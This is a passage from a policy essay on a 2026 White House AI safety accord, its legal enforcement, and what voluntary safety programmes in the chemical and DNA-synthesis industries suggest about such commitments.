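The accord is public, which gives it a better chance of affecting companies that didn't sign it. Cato suggests that courts might start to treat the accord's four duties as standard practice. In a negligence case, a court can consider what other companies in the industry normally do when it decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. Someone harmed by a non-signatory's model could ask why its developer had no outside auditor when six competitors did.

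This would take years of litigation, as Cato accepts, and smaller companies would have to meet a standard they had no part in writing. It would also work only for standards the signatories make public, because a court could hardly blame a small developer for ignoring a detailed standard that six large companies had agreed on in private.

### Punishing a broken promise as deception

Cato also repeats a common argument that the accord has more force than it seems to, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that breaks a public promise. The FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

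If a signatory announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had examined them, the FTC would have a strong case, because the claim would be specific and false. If an auditor had examined the controls and they later failed, the agency would have to show that they weren't "robust", a word the accord doesn't define. The FTC would also have to show that customers care about such promises. The accord's wording would help, since it commits companies to developing AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

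The FTC's penalty for a first offence is usually light. In 2012 Facebook, now Meta, settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid no fine but accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order. A company that breaks the accord would therefore risk years of supervision, and large fines only if it offended again.

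The threat of FTC action gives companies a reason to promise less, because the agency can't accuse a company of breaking a promise it never made. A cautious lawyer would advise a client to replace "will" with "will aim to", or to sign nothing. The effect on the six signatories is probably modest, because they had already published frameworks and safety reports full of claims that the FTC could examine, and the accord's few general sentences added little legal risk. The incentive matters more for a small developer that has published nothing and can avoid the risk by staying silent.

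It is also unclear whether the administration wants the FTC to enforce the accord. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the FTC. But Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose to lead the FTC in 2025, is a vice-chair of the task force overseeing the accord.

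Cato worries more that officials will have too much discretion in enforcing the accord than that they will enforce it too weakly. Since the accord doesn't define the government's role, officials could punish a company they dislike and overlook the same conduct by another. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. A company that fears selective punishment also has less reason to make specific promises, even if it intends to keep them.

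Private lawsuits don't depend on the administration. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. Duball says the suit accuses the company of breaking California's law against computer intrusion. The claim rests on the attack, so it would apply equally to a developer that had made no voluntary commitments.

### What the signatories had done by December

The government's task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On December 3 its members met the six companies and agreed on the accord's first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

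By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The fourth duty is worded more softly, as each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

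These dates improve on the September text, which had none. Anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor, if the company publishes the name. But the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, and the companies will hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. The first board committees may therefore review compliance before any auditor has reported.

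## What voluntary safety programmes achieved in chemicals and DNA synthesis

The joint AI commitments date only from 2023, so they are too recent to show whether they reduce harm. Voluntary safety programmes in chemicals and DNA synthesis have longer records. American chemical companies have run a programme called Responsible Care since 1989. US law requires both members and non-members to report their toxic emissions, so economists can compare the two groups. Companies that make DNA to order have jointly screened for dangerous requests since 2009, and researchers have tested such companies by placing orders that the suppliers should refuse.

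### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people polled didn't distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

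The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, explains that the codes specified what companies had to do but not what they had to achieve. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose by how much, and it could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, and one board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers have much the same freedom under their safety frameworks.

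King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care in 1990, but members were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by production.

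Members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. In a stricter test, which in effect compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But few firms joined or left in those years, so the stricter test could easily have missed an effect. Neither test produced any evidence that membership made firms clean up faster.

Firms that polluted more than usual for their sector were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a kind of insurance for poor performers, making them look like other firms and giving them something to cite in their defence after an accident. A careless AI developer could sign a safety commitment for the same reason.

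Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members by drawing attention to the companies outside it. This would be an odd form of spillover, and it is hard to separate from the effect of government rules, which were also getting stricter.

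### Later studies of pollution and accidents

Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because companies choose whether to join. The programme looks less effective than it is if the companies that join are the ones struggling to cut their pollution, and more effective if they were going to cut it anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001.

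The researchers looked for circumstances that would push a company towards joining the programme without directly affecting the plant they were studying. An earlier draft of their paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it wouldn't by itself reduce pollution at a plant in Louisiana. If pollution at the Louisiana plant changes when Dow faces such pressure elsewhere, membership is the likely reason.

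By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of cuts. The size of the effect is uncertain. For pollution relative to a plant's size, the published paper estimates an increase of 15.1 percent, whereas the draft found increases of 7 to 9 percent in toxic air pollution in some versions of the analysis and no clear change in others. Neither the draft nor the published paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

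Responsible Care's record on accidents looks better. Between 1988 and 2001, membership seems to have prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on how the estimate accounts for companies choosing to join. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. The programme may therefore have worked best where it helped companies do what they already wanted to do. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fits this pattern because its safeguards protect its own users better than they protect other people.

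### What compulsory audits changed

The trade association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002, partly because government rules had come to cover most of the programme's original activities. The share covered rose from 13 percent in 1988 to 75 percent by 2002, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. The association now required independent auditors to certify every member. Audits began in 2005, members had to complete one by the end of 2007, and certificates last three years.

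To find out whether the audits helped, researchers compared how emissions and accidents changed after 2005 among members and non-members. If emissions fell by 10 percent in both groups, for example, the fall would not be attributed to the audits. The published version of the study by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), which followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. The audits may have had a small benefit that these studies couldn't detect, but a large one would probably have shown up.

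The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. They didn't require it to cut pollution to any particular level, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass. The audits in the White House accord of September 2026 have the same weakness.

Audits of management systems are sometimes useful. Vidovic and colleagues' draft describes two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which Responsible Care modelled its certification. Both found that certified plants cut their pollution more than other plants did. The certified plants had volunteered, though, so their managers may have been keener to use the standard.

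King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes need impartial checks and pressure from campaigners or regulators. He also cited a federal report that credited his work with Lenox for helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The studies of certification make that claim hard to accept, at least for emissions and accidents.

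The nuclear industry's programme had stronger enforcement. King and Lenox cite the researcher Joseph Rees, who judged that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, had greatly reduced the risk of accidents at US plants. The institute had few members, which faced less commercial competition than chemical companies, and it had the backing of a government regulator. It twice passed its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. There are also few frontier AI developers, but they compete fiercely, and the Frontier Model Forum has no regulator to which it can report a member that ignores its advice.

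Responsible Care spread widely despite its weak results. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it and other industries had copied it. The rapid spread of AI safety frameworks is therefore weak evidence that they prevent harm.

### How DNA companies screen orders

Scientists routinely order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. Three years later, five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common way to screen orders.

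In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, describes how suppliers screen orders. A supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

The consortium published the first version of its protocol in 2009, before the US government's guidance came out in 2010. Gammack says that the protocol follows that guidance, so the industry and the government probably influenced each other, much as they did over AI safety frameworks.

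Before joining the consortium, a DNA supplier has to show that it can screen orders. EBRC reported in 2022 that the consortium's 23 members at the time never had to show this again after joining. A single test would be even less useful in AI, where a developer may replace its main model several times a year.

### The 80 percent figure

Many accounts put the consortium's market share at 80 percent, a figure that dates from its launch. In November 2009, *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism*, in European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, reported that the five founders together held 80 percent of the synthetic DNA market, while the trade publication GEN wrote that they produced 80 percent of all synthesised genes.

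The 80 percent figure has hardly changed since 2009, although the consortium's membership has more than quadrupled. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, gives it as an estimate of global market share, while the Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* gives it as a share of the industry. Members could still hold 80 percent by coincidence, but it seems much more likely that people have repeated the 2009 figure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says only that the consortium represents the majority of the world's capacity, which is a safer description.

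NTI infers from the 80 percent figure that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. This is a rough guess even if the figure is right, because companies outside the consortium may also screen orders, and a share of sales can differ from a share of orders when orders vary in size.

### What tests of the screening found

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reports that in recent tests, several US companies asked the customer no questions before shipping fragments of viruses that the government regulates as especially dangerous. One would expect a gap like this in a voluntary system, and the consortium has long asked for rules to close it.

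But companies that do screen have also let through orders they should have refused. In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed such orders as a test, and nearly all the screening methods then in use failed to catch them, according to a report published by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the test, writes in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that the orders got through even at companies that check for hazards.

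A consortium could therefore miss dangerous orders even if all its members kept their promise to screen. The 80 percent figure measures how much of the market has accepted the protocol. Even if it is correct, it doesn't measure how much of the danger the protocol stops. Similarly, the number of AI developers that have filters tells us little about how easily someone can get past them.

### The cost of screening when rivals don't

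Gammack writes that screening is expensive, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away a customer, who may then buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost modest, but says that some companies skip screening to save money and gain a market advantage by doing so. The modest cost probably helps explain why voluntary screening has lasted since 2009.

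The burden of screening grows as DNA gets cheaper. If a gene costs $100 to make and the order costs $5 to screen, a rival that doesn't screen can charge about 5 percent less. If making the gene costs only $20 and screening still costs $5, the rival can charge 20 percent less.

Some AI safeguards avoid this problem. A classifier uses computing power each time someone uses the model, so it gets cheaper as computing does. Human work, such as investigating suspicious customers or testing a new model, is more like DNA screening and may become a larger share of a developer's costs as the price of using AI falls.

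Free screening software can reduce the cost for suppliers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, describes how one of the three spent several years building an open-source tool and promoting it around the world. But a free tool can't make a supplier refuse a sale, so responsible suppliers now want a law. They are like AI developers that already do their share of safety work and would gain if the others had to do the same.

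### Where the rules stand in 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced a 2024 framework with a stricter DNA screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the suppliers' defences itself.

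The penalties fall mainly on buyers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Few suppliers can afford to lose federally funded laboratories as customers, so the policy should change the practice of companies that never joined the consortium.

The policy doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories or individuals, and a supplier that serves only those customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise it, and NIST's work depends on funding. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House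 has a similar bill, but in mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to combine the two and pass the result in its next session.

Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own screening rules. Australia had no rule requiring importers to use suppliers that screen as of May, when campaigners called for one (EIN Presswire, *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap*, 2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

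A US policy with outside testing and penalties came 17 years after the consortium's protocol. The first AI safety framework appeared in 2023, and about two years later California required large developers to follow their own frameworks. That is much faster, but California's law has no equivalent of NIST's tests.

### What carries over to AI

| | US chemical industry | DNA synthesis | Frontier AI |
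|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can measure | Toxic emissions from each plant | Whether suppliers refuse test orders | Whether models refuse test requests |
| Outside checks | Audits of management systems since 2005 | A test on joining the consortium, with NIST testing to follow | Some government testing, with company audits to follow |
| Penalty for breaking a promise | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Loss of federally funded customers once the new policy applies | Fines under California and EU law, but none in the joint commitments |

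King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because the law made non-members publish the same data as members. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI is one of these, because although anyone can test whether a model refuses a request, there is no public record of how much fraud or hacking people have committed using each developer's models. California's reports fill only part of this gap, since they cover only very serious incidents.

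Even with better records, we couldn't be sure whether commitments prevent catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent a year, and good safeguards would cut it to 1 percent. The chance of five years without one would be about 90 percent without the safeguards and 95 percent with them, so we would learn almost nothing about the safeguards from a clean record. Chemical emissions are much easier to study because every plant produces them every year.

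Auditors can avoid this problem by testing the safeguard itself. NIST's planned tests of DNA suppliers are a better example for AI to follow than Responsible Care's certificates. An AI auditor would try to get dangerous help from a model and record how often the attempts succeeded, as government institutes and firms such as Irregular already do. A developer would have to pass again with each new model.

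Partial coverage can also give more protection in the DNA industry than in AI. The Institute for Progress's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that about 80 percent of suppliers would have to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. This figure is a target and is unrelated to the claim about market share. Incomplete screening can still deter people who don't know which suppliers check, because a suspicious order leaves a record that could reach the police. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can test it privately, and no supplier sees the request. Safeguards at 80 percent of AI developers would therefore achieve much less against harms that need only one unguarded model.

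Governments could copy the pressure on buyers by requiring public agencies and the researchers they fund to use only AI models that have passed outside tests. Developers that never signed a commitment would then have a reason to get their models tested. But this wouldn't affect criminals who download a model for free. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also shows that a government can use its purchasing power to punish a developer for keeping restrictions on how its models are used.

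The closest parallel to open-weight models is the benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Its manufacturer doesn't see each order, so the new US policy requires the machine to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. No comparable lock exists for open-weight models, and users can copy them without limit, whereas each synthesiser has to be made in a factory. A rule for open-weight models would therefore have to apply before release.

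DNA screening also gives some protection when an AI developer's safeguards fail, since a person with dangerous advice from a model still needs biological materials. In June 2026, the heads of major AI labs supported a call for compulsory screening, according to HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026). The labs benefit when another industry shares the burden, but they have a good argument, because if each barrier independently stopped half of all attempts, the two together would stop three quarters.

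Joshua and colleagues say that many screening systems need improvement because of advances in AI, and that screening could become less reliable than they once hoped. They are now also working on safeguards for contract laboratories and suppliers of other biological materials.
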